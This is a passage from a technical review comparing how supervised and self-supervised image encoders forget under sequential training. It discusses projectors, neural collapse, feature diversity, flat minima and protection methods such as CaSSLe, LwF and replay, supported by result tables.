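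Some of that 88.8% must come from training on CIFAR-100 rather than from what the encoder retained from CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 is close to CIFAR-10 in style, and its classes include animals and vehicles. The plain supervised encoder's exclusion score of +1.9 implies that an encoder trained only on CIFAR-100 reached about 79.4% on CIFAR-10. The plain encoder was 14.3 points above that level at its peak and 1.9 points above it after CIFAR-100, so it kept about an eighth of its lead. Barlow Twins scored −1.8, and the encoder with a projector kept the most of the three.

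All results were worse when the second dataset was SVHN, which contains images of house numbers. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 ended at 54.9% for Barlow Twins and 62.7% for the supervised encoder with a projector. These are losses of about 34 and 31 points from their CIFAR-10 scores in the table above, so the projector's advantage in forgetting nearly disappears when the two datasets have little in common, though the supervised encoder still finished almost eight points ahead. Barlow Twins had an exclusion score of −3.7. Taken literally, this means that an encoder trained only on SVHN would have scored 58.6% on CIFAR-10, better than one trained on CIFAR-10 first and then on SVHN.

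Barlow Twins scored positive when Marczak and colleagues trained it with the supervised recipe, so these negative scores aren't proof that training without labels has no lasting effect on the representation. The exclusion scores are therefore the weakest evidence against self-supervised training, and the accuracy figures are the strongest.

Marczak and colleagues trained encoders sequentially on all six ordered pairs of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Barlow Twins usually did better than plain supervised training on the first dataset and worse on the second. The pair in the table is an exception, since plain supervised training did better on both. Supervised training with a projector usually beat both methods on both datasets and had the highest average.

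### Choices inside the projector

A projector is a network, so its designers must choose its depth and width and decide what to do with it between tasks.

The last of these choices, whether to start the next task with a new random projector or the trained one from the previous task, comes up only in sequential training. Marczak and colleagues tried both and measured k-NN accuracy after the final task.

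| Encoder | CIFAR-10, new projector | CIFAR-10, old projector | CIFAR-100, new projector | CIFAR-100, old projector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised with projector | 65.9% | 65.0% | 61.9% | 60.1% |
| Barlow Twins | 76.1% | 76.2% | 54.9% | 54.1% |
| SimCLR | 72.0% | 72.4% | 47.4% | 48.9% |

They suspect that a supervised projector accumulates knowledge of one task's classes, which then interferes with learning the next task. A self-supervised projector has less need to be replaced because it does the same job in every task, matching views of one image. The evidence for this explanation is thin. On CIFAR-10, every difference is within the spread between runs. On CIFAR-100, the SimCLR results fit the explanation, but the Barlow Twins results go slightly the other way. For the supervised encoder, replacing the projector gives a real but small gain, under two points compared with the 17 that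 the projector itself adds, so most of the benefit remains without a reset.

The projector's depth and width matter more, at least for transfer. Sariyildiz and colleagues varied both in their ImageNet experiments and used multi-crop in every run. They measured transfer as the log-odds of a correct answer, averaged over the 13 datasets.

| Hidden layers in the projector | Width of each | ImageNet accuracy | Transfer (log-odds) |
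|---|---|---|---|
| none | n/a | 79.7% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 512 | 80.0% | 0.82 |
| 1 | 2,048 | 79.8% | 1.15 |
| 1 | 8,192 | 79.4% | 1.22 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 78.6% | 1.31 |
| 3 | 2,048 | 77.5% | 1.33 |

Most of the gain in transfer comes from the first hidden layer. At a width of 2,048, it raises the log-odds from 0.25 to 1.15, which multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.5, without lowering ImageNet accuracy. Each further layer improves transfer slightly but lowers accuracy on the encoder's training classes by about a point. Changing the projector's output size or normalising its input made little difference. Each encoder was trained only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point are not meaningful, but the drop from 79.8% to 77.5% is steady enough to believe.

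Their projector and the one from Wang and colleagues both apply *batch normalisation* after each hidden layer, rescaling every number using its mean and spread across the batch.

The trade-off between the training classes and everything else also matters for sequences, because at the end of a five-task sequence the encoder has only just been trained on the last 20 classes. Testing it on the other 80 is much like a transfer test, since it relies on features that the latest training did not require. If the ImageNet pattern carries over, a long sequence should favour a deeper projector than a short one, and a researcher who tunes the depth on the first task alone will choose one that is too shallow. This prediction is based on single-dataset training and may not hold for sequences.

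A projector doesn't protect against overtraining. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, supervised encoders with a projector also got worse when Marczak and colleagues trained them for many passes per task. In the transfer experiments of Wang and colleagues, however, an encoder with a projector kept improving between 100 and 300 passes. That encoder was trained in a single run on hundreds of classes. An encoder in a 20-task sequence trains on five classes at a time, so it may well run out of useful things to learn much sooner.

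### How far the result reaches

The sequential experiments all used small convolutional networks trained from random weights, and the largest dataset was ImageNet-100. Wang and colleagues and Sariyildiz and colleagues showed that the projector helps a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but only for transfer. In a large pre-trained transformer the gain could be about the same, or it could be smaller, since some supervised transformers already forget less as they get deeper.

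Unequal training also weakens the comparison. On CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, the encoders received similar numbers of weight updates per task, about 19,500 for the self-supervised ones and 15,600 for the supervised ones. But the self-supervised encoders processed five times as many images, with two views of each, so the supervised encoder with a projector won with much less computation. Critics could still object that it was not trained with the same strong augmentations and long schedule, and that Barlow Twins was not given a recipe designed for sequential training. A direct test would need a tuned recipe for each.

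Supervised training needs someone to label every chunk as it arrives. A robot exploring a new city, or a lab ingesting web images, has nobody to do this, so the comparison in this section does not apply to them. Masip and colleagues describe an intermediate option, Kaizen, which trains its encoder without labels and updates a classifier on top whenever a labelled image arrives. When labels are already available, the case for ignoring them rests mostly on sequences with very few classes per task.

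Drift is another practical drawback. Marczak and colleagues found that the encoder with a projector drifted the most after CIFAR-10. A system that has to classify old images with stored class means would therefore do better with the plain encoder, despite its worse features, unless it can correct the drift.

### Later work

Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly not addressed this result directly. *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, from 2025, comes closest for supervised training. It mainly studies how to limit the information that passes through the projector, and one experiment applies the idea to labelled CIFAR-100. A baseline with a projector scored 71.85%, a version with a penalty on the projector scored 72.65%, and a version that restricts the projector's outputs to ten discrete values scored 72.85%. These gains, measured in ordinary joint training, are at most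 one point, which suggests that the exact design of the projector matters far less than having one.

Results from speech give some reason for caution about the projector. *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (2026) compares methods with and without one. SimCLR and MoCo did better without a projector, while SwAV, VICReg and DINO did better with one, and the same held when true speaker labels were used to choose the positive pairs. The study also found that a method needs a projector less when its training objective is closer to the final test. This fits the image results reasonably well. In a sequence split by class, the objective of task five has little to do with the classes of task one, so the encoder needs the projector as a buffer. If every task asked for the same distinctions, as in a sequence of visual styles with fixed classes, the projector might help much less. Plain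 supervised training did best on one such sequence, DomainNet, in the experiments of Fini and colleagues.

The 2026 survey by Masip and colleagues attributes the robustness of self-supervised encoders to task-independent features and flatter loss minima. It cites the projector study only as evidence that distillation through a projector improves supervised baselines too, even though the two papers share an author, Bartłomiej Twardowski. So the survey's general statement that self-supervised objectives give more stable features than supervised ones is about supervised encoders without a projector.

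Hess and colleagues have published the code for their 2026 comparison of cross-entropy, Barlow Twins and I-JEPA on random chunks, so filling this gap could take little work. Adding a supervised run with a projector and scoring it against their ensemble would show how much of the projector's benefit comes from less forgetting and how much from features that were better to begin with.

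## Feature diversity and flat minima as explanations

Masip and colleagues give two reasons why self-supervised encoders resist forgetting. First, training without labels keeps many independent kinds of information about an image, while training on labels discards whatever the labels don't need. Second, self-supervised training is supposed to end in a *flat minimum*, a region where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, so training on the next task does less damage. Both properties differ between self-supervised and supervised encoders in the experiments that measured them, but it is much harder to show that either one causes the difference in forgetting.

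### Neural collapse

Researchers usually keep training an image classifier after it gets every training image right. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, examined the last-layer features during this late phase. They found that the features of all the training images in a class converged to nearly the same point, and named this *neural collapse*. The class means also moved into a highly symmetric arrangement, which makes the classes easy to separate with a linear head.

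With 20 classes, complete collapse leaves 20 points, which differ along at most 19 of the 512 directions in a ResNet-18's feature space.

Suppose task one contains dolphins and otters, and task two contains 20 kinds of vehicle. After task two, a collapsed encoder represents every image by how it compares with the 20 vehicles. Dolphins and otters resemble none of them, so their representations may be similar. A new probe then can't separate them, because it can only recombine the features the encoder still produces. Probes on old classes stay well above chance because real encoders collapse less completely, and old images needn't map to the same points as the vehicles.

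In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found several settings where more collapse on the training images was associated with lower accuracy on test images and on other datasets. This is consistent with the idea that collapse is bad for all classes except the current ones.

### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) found a related compression across the depth of a network in *The Tunnel Effect*. They fitted a linear probe to every layer of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. The first seven layers were enough for 95% of the final accuracy. The remaining layers, which they called the tunnel, added almost no accuracy but compressed the features into about ten directions, the number of classes. This compression began within the first 75 weight updates.

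Probes for ten CIFAR-100 classes the network had never seen usually worked best just before the tunnel and got worse inside it. Tunnels were longer when the network trained on fewer classes, but adding images without adding classes made no difference. Sequences split by class, where each task may have only two or five classes, are therefore close to a worst case for supervised training.

Masarczyk and colleagues then trained a VGG-19 on two CIFAR-10 tasks in sequence, each with five classes. Accuracy on the first task fell from 92.0% to 50.8% after the second. A classifier retrained for the first task reached 56.1% on the tunnel's output and 74.4% on the features that enter the tunnel. Much of the information about the first task was therefore still in the network, but the last layers were removing it.

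Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, ran a similar experiment with a ResNet-18 and two 50-class tasks from ImageNet-100. They got the opposite result, because in this network the last layers helped to recover the old task. With images of 32 by 32 pixels, retraining on first-task data recovered 51.4% accuracy with the tunnel layers in place and 45.6% without them. With larger images the figures were 57.2% and 52.5%.

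They also trained 64 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 to see when tunnels form. Thirty-nine had a strong tunnel and four had practically none. Training with more classes, larger images or random image alterations weakened the tunnel. Averaged over the unfamiliar datasets they tested, the last feature layer kept 78% of the best layer's accuracy with alterations and 64% without them. Of eight standard encoders trained on all of ImageNet, with or without labels, six had no tunnel. The other two, a ResNet-50 trained with labels and one trained without, had weak tunnels.

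Feature compression is worst for small images with few classes, as in the CIFAR sequences behind many of the early claims. If compression fully explained the self-supervised advantage, that advantage should mostly vanish with large images and hundreds of classes per task. But Hu and colleagues used 250 ImageNet classes per chunk, and their supervised encoders still fell much further short of joint training than MoCo v2 did. Either even a weak tunnel does substantial harm, or something else also contributes.

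### Measuring diversity

To measure how many directions an encoder uses, take the features of many images and compute their covariance matrix $C$. The singular value decomposition

$$C = U S V^\top$$

gives a list of singular values on the diagonal of $S$. Each one is the variance of the features along one direction, from largest to smallest, and the whole list is the *spectrum*. If five directions have variances of 60, 30, 8, 1 and 1, the first three cover 98% of the total, so an encoder with this spectrum effectively uses about three. If all five variances are 20, it uses all five.

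Marczak and colleagues plotted spectra after each task for three kinds of training and marked how many directions it took to cover 95% of the variance.

| Training | Shape of the spectrum | Change over five tasks | Change over two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain supervised | steep, with about as many main directions as classes | diversity falls | falls, except from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 |
| Barlow Twins | much flatter | diversity rises | almost no change |
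| Supervised with projector | close to Barlow Twins | diversity rises | diversity rises |

The exception in the first row supports the neural collapse account. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so even a fully collapsed encoder would need up to 99 directions instead of nine.

Hu and colleagues found the same difference at larger scale. On 50,000 images from the first chunk, MoCo v2's singular values were more even than the supervised encoder's on all three ImageNet sequences. However, they decomposed the feature matrix, and its singular values behave like the square roots of the variances. The same encoder would therefore look more diverse on their plots than on those of Marczak and colleagues, so only comparisons within one study make sense.

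A flat spectrum doesn't guarantee that an encoder retains what it learned, since even pure noise would have a flat spectrum. When Barlow Twins moved from CIFAR-10 to house numbers, its feature diversity stayed nearly constant, yet it lost much of its accuracy on CIFAR-10. An encoder can replace directions useful for animals with directions useful for digits without changing the number of directions.

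### The projector as an intervention

The strongest evidence that feature diversity matters comes from adding a projector to supervised training. This makes the spectrum much like that of Barlow Twins and cuts forgetting of CIFAR-10 after training on CIFAR-100 to about a third. Adding a projector changes far less than switching to Barlow Twins, which differs from a supervised encoder in too many ways for a comparison of their spectra to be much help in identifying causes.

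But the projector also changes other things, including which gradients reach the encoder, so diversity might be a by-product of whatever reduces the forgetting. One way to check would be to vary the projector in steps and see whether diversity and accuracy rise together. Marczak and colleagues measured accuracy this way. On five-task CIFAR-100, k-NN accuracy was 46.7% with a linear projector, 57.3% with batch normalisation added, and 61.5% with the complete nonlinear projector. Most of the gain thus came from batch normalisation, which only rescales each number to a standard spread. Their spectra cover only the complete projector, so it isn't known whether diversity rose in the same steps.

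The projector also matters more than the earlier SupCon results suggested. On the same sequence, SupCon scored 23.7% without a projector, 49.4% with its usual one and 58.1% with the larger one from t-ReX. With a suitable projector, the supervised losses scored within a few points of each other.

A cleaner test of diversity would leave out the projector and add a penalty that directly stops supervised features from collapsing, such as the variance and covariance terms of VICReg. Diversity would be a good explanation if forgetting then fell as much as it does with a projector, but not if the spectrum flattened and forgetting stayed the same.

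### How self-supervised features change along a sequence

Self-supervised features also deteriorate, and a spectrum can fail to show it. In *On the Geometry of Forgetting in Continual Self-Supervised Learning*, a Brown University study, Chakravarthy trained ResNet-18 models with SimCLR, Barlow Twins and VICReg on CIFAR-100, split into five sequential tasks of 20 classes. Chakravarthy ran each method with and without replay and applied three diagnostics.

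The first splits the variance of the features into the spread among altered views of the same image, which should be small, and the spread among different images, which should be large. (Chakravarthy calls these "intra-class" and "inter-class", although the calculation doesn't use class labels.) Without replay, the ratio of inter-class to intra-class variance fell from about 0.24 to 0.16 for Barlow Twins over the five tasks. For VICReg it fell steeply and then partly recovered, and for SimCLR it rose from about 0.36 to 0.45.

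According to the study's summary, the structure separating images degrades faster in all three methods, but its SimCLR results show the opposite. SimCLR's loss explicitly pushes different images apart, which plausibly explains the rise. SimCLR also had the best probe accuracy of the three, whereas Fini and colleagues found it well behind Barlow Twins on the same kind of sequence, so the training recipe probably influenced these results.

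Results for Barlow Twins show why one measure of diversity isn't enough. Marczak and colleagues found that its representations used more directions after each of five tasks. Chakravarthy found that different images became less distinct relative to the noise from alterations such as cropping and colour changes. Both can be true, because an encoder can spread its variance over more directions while a growing share of that variance comes from those alterations.

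The second diagnostic compares *subspaces*. For the first task's images, Chakravarthy found the set of directions that covers 95% of the variance, then measured the angles between this set and the corresponding set after each later task. If the angles are $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$, the distance is

$$d = \sqrt{\theta_1^2 + \dots + \theta_k^2}$$

Identical planes have a distance of 0. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have angles of 0 and 90 degrees, so the distance between them is about 1.57. The first task's subspace drifted further with each new task under all three methods. Replay reduced the drift and raised probe accuracy by two or three points.

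Drift alone isn't forgetting, since a new probe can undo a rotation of the features.

The third diagnostic concerns the gradient of the loss when a new task begins. For all three methods, the gradient aligned more with the directions that separate images than with those that vary among views of one image. For VICReg, the two alignment values at the first task boundary were about 5.3 and less than 0.8. Chakravarthy concludes that self-supervised training tends to overwrite exactly the structure that a probe needs. This goes a little far, since separating the new task's images also requires changes along those directions, and such changes don't necessarily damage that structure.

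The study included no supervised encoder. It therefore can't say whether these processes are slower without labels, only that diverse features don't stop them.

### Why a flat minimum might help

The case for flat minima starts from a short calculation. Let $\theta$ be the weights after task one, $\Delta$ the change that task two makes to them, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss on task one. Training has nearly finished, so the slope of $\mathcal{L}$ at $\theta$ is close to zero and the curvature decides how much the loss rises. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, write it as

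$$\mathcal{L}(\theta + \Delta) - \mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert^2\, \kappa$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and $\kappa$ is the curvature in the direction of $\Delta$. Forgetting then depends on two things, how far the weights move and how sharply the old loss curves in that direction. With a quarter of the curvature, the same move costs a quarter as much, or the weights can move twice as far for the same cost.

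The approximation only holds for small changes. Also, $\kappa$ is the curvature only in the direction that training on task two takes, and a minimum could be flat in most directions but steep in that one.

### Sharpness of supervised and self-supervised encoders

Hu and colleagues proposed flatness as the reason for MoCo v2's low forgetting and tried to measure it. The two kinds of encoder have different losses, so they used k-NN accuracy for both. Their sharpness measure is

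$$\Phi(\epsilon) = \max_{\lVert z \rVert \le \epsilon \lVert \theta \rVert} \frac{a(\theta) - a(\theta + z)}{a(\theta)}$$

where $a$ is the k-NN accuracy on images from the first chunk. In words, it is the largest relative fall in accuracy when the weights move by at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of their own length. A fall from 60% to 51% would count as 0.15. They couldn't compute the maximum exactly, so they tried 50 random changes and took the worst.

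| Sequence | With labels, radius 0.1 | MoCo v2, radius 0.1 | With labels, radius 0.3 | MoCo v2, radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Random classes | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Distant classes | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

MoCo v2 had flatter minima in every comparison. The smaller radius is more informative because the supervised encoders lost nearly all their accuracy at the larger one.

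Differences in sharpness don't follow differences in forgetting very well. At the smaller radius, the gap in sharpness was widest on the random split and narrowest on distant classes, whereas the gap in forgetting was widest on distant classes. Hu and colleagues warn that values from different sequences aren't comparable, because the first chunk has 1,000 classes in the random split and 250 in the others. That warning is fair, but it also means the table shows only that the flatter encoder forgot less in each of three pairs, not that flatness predicts the amount of forgetting.

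Random weight changes are also a weak stand-in for training. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so 50 random directions will almost certainly miss the direction in which training on the next chunk moves them. Another known problem is that sharpness can change when someone rescales a network's weights without changing its outputs. Scaling the radius by the length of the weights helps but doesn't remove this problem, since one layer can grow while another shrinks.

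Hu and colleagues also moved in a straight line from the weights after chunk one to the weights after chunk two, to get closer to the real direction of training, and measured k-NN performance along the way. Performance fell more slowly for MoCo v2, and on the random split it even improved. But the line ends at the encoder after chunk two, and forgetting is that encoder's loss of accuracy on chunk one. If an encoder forgets less, its performance will fall more slowly along the line almost by definition, so the plot can't explain why it forgets less.

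The two explanations may overlap. If an encoder spreads its information over many directions, randomly disturbing the weights may spoil some of those directions and still leave each image near its old neighbours. MoCo v2 had both the more even spectrum and the lower sharpness, so its feature diversity might partly explain its low sharpness.

### Loss landscapes after the first and last task

Madaan and colleagues plotted the loss landscape of the first of 20 tasks around the encoder's weights, once just after training on that task and once after training on the last. Each plot is a surface showing the loss as the weights move along two random directions.

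Just after the first task, the loss surfaces for supervised and self-supervised training looked much alike. After the last task, the self-supervised surfaces were flatter and smoother. Madaan and colleagues attribute the difference to forgetting, which they say damages the loss surfaces of old tasks under supervised training.

In that account flatness is an effect of low forgetting, while Hu and colleagues treat it as the cause. If a flat minimum protected the encoder from forgetting, the loss surfaces should already differ at the end of task one. Masip and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that self-supervised training produces flatter landscapes, but do not mention that the studies disagree about cause and effect.

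The plots are weak evidence in either direction, though. Madaan and colleagues calculated the loss with a randomly weighted linear classifier, to treat both kinds of encoder equally. With a random head, a network's predictions are no better than chance, and its loss on five classes will be around $\ln 5$, or 1.6, or worse. The encoder's weights are not at a minimum of this loss, so the calculation above doesn't apply. A surface could even look flat because the random head's output hardly changes when the encoder does.

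### How far the weights move

Forgetting depends on how far an encoder's weights move as well as on how flat the minimum is, but weight movement gets little attention. In CIFAR-100 experiments by Galashov and colleagues, lowering the encoder's learning rate was enough to remove most of the supervised forgetting on ten tasks. Supervised and self-supervised recipes differ greatly in learning rate and training length, so comparing only sharpness leaves out a factor that may matter as much.

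Recent theory is more useful on this point than on labels. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies forgetting under stochastic gradient descent without assuming a particular architecture. It compares a learning rate that restarts its decay at each task boundary with one that keeps decaying through the whole sequence, and works out how the effect of changing one old training image carries through later tasks in each case.

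*Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025) bounds how far a supervised network's old features remain from the originals after the best linear realignment. The bound rises as tasks accumulate and then levels off, sooner in deeper layers and later in wider networks. Its final height is set by the size of the representation space, which here means the length of the longest feature vector rather than the number of directions in use. Neither theory compares training with and without labels, so neither can show whether diversity or flatness is the better explanation.

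### Making minima flatter on purpose

The best evidence that flatness itself reduces forgetting comes from experiments that change flatness. Watts and colleagues trained some language models of 20 to 150 million parameters with AdamW, a standard optimiser, and others with *sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM). For each update, SAM moves the weights a small step in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours regions where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, but takes about twice as much computation per step.

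They then fine-tuned each model on new material, such as computer code or mathematics, and measured how much its loss on the original kind of text rose. When 60-million-parameter models learned code equally well, this loss rose by about 0.1 for those first trained with SAM and 0.5 for those first trained with AdamW. SAM models still forgot less when both models had the same loss before fine-tuning, so SAM's slower training doesn't explain the benefit.

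The curvature along the fine-tuning direction was lower after SAM, as the formula requires. The formula usually overestimated the damage, especially for models trained on more text, so it works as a rough upper limit.

Watts and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model, using SAM only for a short final stage. This reduced forgetting by 31% when the model was fine-tuned on one mathematics dataset, 22% on another and 35% on instructions, but not on text about music. They don't know why. These scores all use the model's own outputs, so some of the forgetting that SAM prevented may have been misalignment that a new probe would have fixed.

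In continual learning with labels, *C-Flat++* (2025) adds a preference for flat regions to existing methods and reports consistent improvements. It also warns that relying only on the largest rise in loss within a radius can favour sharper minima over flatter ones. Hu and colleagues used a measure of this type. *Beyond Sharpness* (2026) describes sharpness-aware methods as still underexplored in continual learning.

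Flatter minima reduce forgetting when the training objective stays the same, but that doesn't show that flatness explains the gap in forgetting between supervised and self-supervised encoders. Testing that would require training a supervised encoder with SAM until it was as flat as a self-supervised one, then measuring how much of the gap remained. It would also help to measure the sharpness of a supervised encoder with a projector, since it forgets little and nobody seems to know whether its minima are flat.

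The language models of Watts and colleagues give some reason to doubt the result, because training without labels was not enough to produce a flat minimum in them. They learned by predicting the next word, which is a self-supervised objective, yet under AdamW they became sharper and easier to damage the longer they trained. A higher peak learning rate or a shorter final decay made them flatter.

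## What protection against forgetting does to the comparison

Watts and colleagues made language models forget less by changing how they were first trained. Most methods against forgetting act later, while the network trains on a new task. These include replay, *distillation* (keeping the current network's features or outputs predictive of an earlier copy's) and *weight regularisation* (holding important weights near their old values). Nearly all the comparisons so far left both encoders unprotected, but someone who expects forgetting would normally use one of these methods. When both are protected, the ranking often changes, because plain supervised training has much more to gain.

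### Learning without Forgetting

LwF works only for networks with a class head. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, designed it for a classifier that must learn new classes after its old images are gone:

1. Run the new task's images through the old network and record the probabilities that it gives to the old classes.
2. Add output units with random weights for the new classes.
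3. Train only those new units until they converge.
4. Train the whole network on the new labels, with a penalty for moving the old classes' probabilities away from the recorded ones.

Suppose the old network was trained only on otters, seals and dolphins, and the new task contains lorries. For one lorry, it might assign 90% to otter, 9% to seal and 1% to dolphin. These probabilities are meaningless as a classification, but they record how the old features respond to the image. Before comparing them with the new network's outputs, LwF takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to one. This gives about 70%, 22% and 7%, so the smaller values carry more weight. Li and Hoiem found that the exact form of the penalty mattered little. They also accept that the new images may not represent the old ones well.

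SimCLR and Barlow Twins have no old head to preserve. Penalising any difference between the old and new feature vectors instead would be too strict. For example, an encoder might have one feature for fur, one for fins and a third that is always zero. If the next task contains birds, the encoder could use the third feature for feathers. The penalty would then rise with every bird, although the encoder has lost no information about fur or fins.

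### CaSSLe and PFR

Fini and colleagues solved this problem with a small extra network, the *predictor*, which translates new features into old ones. Their method, CaSSLe, goes like this:

1. When a new task begins, copy the encoder and its projector and freeze the copy.
2. Make two altered views of each new image, pass them through the current network to get the vectors $z^A$ and $z^B$, and compute the usual self-supervised loss.
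3. Pass the same views through the frozen copy to get $\bar z^A$ and $\bar z^B$.
4. Pass $z^A$ and $z^B$ through the predictor $g$, which has two layers.
5. Use the self-supervised loss a second time, now to match each predicted vector to the frozen copy's vector for the same view.
6. Add the two losses and update the current network and the predictor.

For one view, the total is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SSL}}(z^A, z^B) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SSL}}\big(g(z^A), \bar z^A\big)$$

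With SimCLR, the positive for a view becomes the frozen copy's version of that view, and other images in the batch supply the negatives. With Barlow Twins, the second term pushes the matrix of correlations between predicted and frozen vectors towards the identity.

If $g$ can reproduce the old vectors from the new ones, the new vectors contain all the information in the old ones. The feather feature incurs no penalty, since $g$ can ignore it. The old information is guaranteed to be kept only for the current task's images, because the old images are no longer available.

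CaSSLe depends heavily on its predictor. On CIFAR-100 in five tasks, SimCLR reached 58.3% with CaSSLe, 52.6% with the predictor removed and 48.9% with no protection. Making the predictor linear lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, so a linear map provides nearly all of the predictor's benefit. A new linear probe can undo much the same kind of change. The choice of loss matters less. In a two-task test, SimCLR, Barlow Twins and BYOL each did best when they reused their own loss for the matching, beating the next best choice by 0.5 to 2.6 points.

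Like CaSSLe, projected functional regularisation (PFR), from Gomez-Villa, Twardowski and colleagues' *Continually Learning Self-Supervised Representations with Projected Functional Regularization* (2021), trains a small network to map current features back to old ones. But PFR works on the encoder's own features, whereas CaSSLe works on the projector's output. PFR measures the match by cosine similarity whatever the main loss is, and the researcher has to choose the penalty's weight. Since PFR needs neither a projector nor a self-supervised loss, it can also protect an encoder trained with cross-entropy.

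Both methods require extra computation. Fini and colleagues report that CaSSLe increases time and memory use by about 30%. CaSSLe also requires knowing when a new task begins.

### Protection on one side only

Early studies of protected self-supervised encoders mostly compared them with supervised encoders that had no protection. The table gives linear-probe accuracy with CaSSLe and the gain over plain sequential training.

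| Training | ImageNet-100, by class | Gain | ImageNet-100, random split | Gain | DomainNet | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 68.2% | +5.1 | 74.9% | +3.6 | 55.5% | +5.2 |
| MoCo v2+ | 68.8% | +6.8 | 71.9% | +2.4 | 46.7% | +3.5 |
| SimCLR | 68.0% | +6.5 | 72.1% | +3.2 | 50.0% | +4.9 |
| BYOL | 66.4% | +0.4 | 73.3% | −0.7 | 55.1% | +4.5 |
| SwAV | 66.0% | +1.6 | 71.3% | +0.5 | 54.3% | +4.7 |
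| VICReg | 64.8% | +3.5 | 72.3% | +2.1 | 52.9% | +3.6 |
| SupCon | 69.6% | +8.0 | 76.9% | +2.6 | 56.7% | +4.6 |
| Supervised, no protection | 63.1% | n/a | 75.9% | n/a | 55.9% | n/a |

On the class split, all six self-supervised methods with CaSSLe beat the supervised encoder, but that encoder had no protection against forgetting. On the other two sequences, none of them beat it, even with this advantage. SupCon is the fairest comparison in the table because it uses labels and had the same protection. It beat the best self-supervised method on all three sequences, by 0.8, 2.0 and 1.2 points. The margins are small, and the first could easily be noise.

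CaSSLe nearly eliminated measured forgetting on the class split. For Barlow Twins, forgetting fell from 10.7 points to 1.3, but the encoder still finished 12 points below joint training, so most of that shortfall must have another cause.

The protected runs of Hu and colleagues have the same imbalance. They protected MoCo v2 on the distant classes with Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), a form of weight regularisation that needs no labels. MAS adds a penalty to the loss,

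$$\lambda \sum_i \Omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

where $\theta_i^*$ is the old value of weight $i$. The importance $\Omega_i$ measures how strongly the squared length of the encoder's output responds to that weight, averaged over images. An unimportant weight can move freely, and an important one can move only at a cost. They also combined MAS with replay of 10% of the images from every earlier chunk.

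| MoCo v2 on distant classes | Points below joint training after 2 chunks | After 3 | After 4 | Training time for the fourth chunk | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 2.34 | 3.81 | 4.62 | 16.6 hours | 35 GB |
| MAS | 1.82 | 2.73 | 3.17 | 18.1 hours | 35 GB |
| MAS and replay | 1.47 | 2.01 | 2.10 | 26.4 hours | 46 GB |
| Joint training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66.6 hours | 140 GB |

MAS and replay together removed more than half of the shortfall and took well under half the time of joint training. On the sequence of DomainNet styles, replay alone closed the whole gap on the few-shot test. These results are good reasons to use protection with MoCo v2, but they don't strengthen the case for training without labels, because the supervised encoder's 15.75-point shortfall comes from a run with neither MAS nor replay.

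### How many images replay needs

Fini and colleagues had much less success with replay. On CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, ordinary replay raised SimCLR by 1.4 points, Barlow Twins by 0.3 and BYOL by 2.0, while CaSSLe raised them by 9.4, 6.1 and 9.5. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), another weight-regularisation method, beat replay on all three, with gains of 2.4 to 4.7 points.

They give two reasons for the failure. First, a supervised replay buffer stores labels as well as images, and the labels help retrain the old classes' part of the head, but a self-supervised buffer has no labels. Second, self-supervised training makes hundreds of passes over the data, so the network sees the same few stored images repeatedly and overfits to them. In 2026, Masip and colleagues still list this overfitting as a main risk of replay.

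The size of the buffer probably explains much of the disagreement with Hu and colleagues. Fini's group stored 500 images in total, or 1% of CIFAR-100. A tenth of one ImageNet chunk is about 32,000 images, and it is much harder to overfit to those. (LUMP, which blends stored images with new ones instead of showing them unchanged, also helped more than ordinary replay in the CIFAR-100 test, though still less than CaSSLe.)

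### Protection on both sides

Marczak and colleagues added protection against forgetting to supervised and self-supervised encoders trained on the same four sequences. They used LwF or PFR for methods with a class head, and CaSSLe or PFR for the contrastive methods and Barlow Twins. The table gives k-NN accuracy over all classes after the last task.

| Training | Protection | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | ImageNet-100, 5 tasks |
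|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain supervised | none | 59.8% | 45.3% | 23.1% | 40.4% |
| Plain supervised | LwF | 69.6% | 62.9% | 51.5% | 67.0% |
| Plain supervised | PFR | 71.0% | 63.3% | 52.3% | 65.0% |
| Supervised with projector | LwF | 72.6% | 58.7% | 51.9% | 60.4% |
| Supervised with projector | PFR | 76.3% | 63.6% | 54.5% | 65.2% |
| SupCon | CaSSLe | 75.1% | 61.1% | 49.2% | 70.4% |
| SupCon | PFR | 78.1% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 68.0% |
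| Barlow Twins | none | 76.2% | 54.1% | 40.0% | 57.0% |
| Barlow Twins | CaSSLe | 80.9% | 58.6% | 49.3% | 64.9% |
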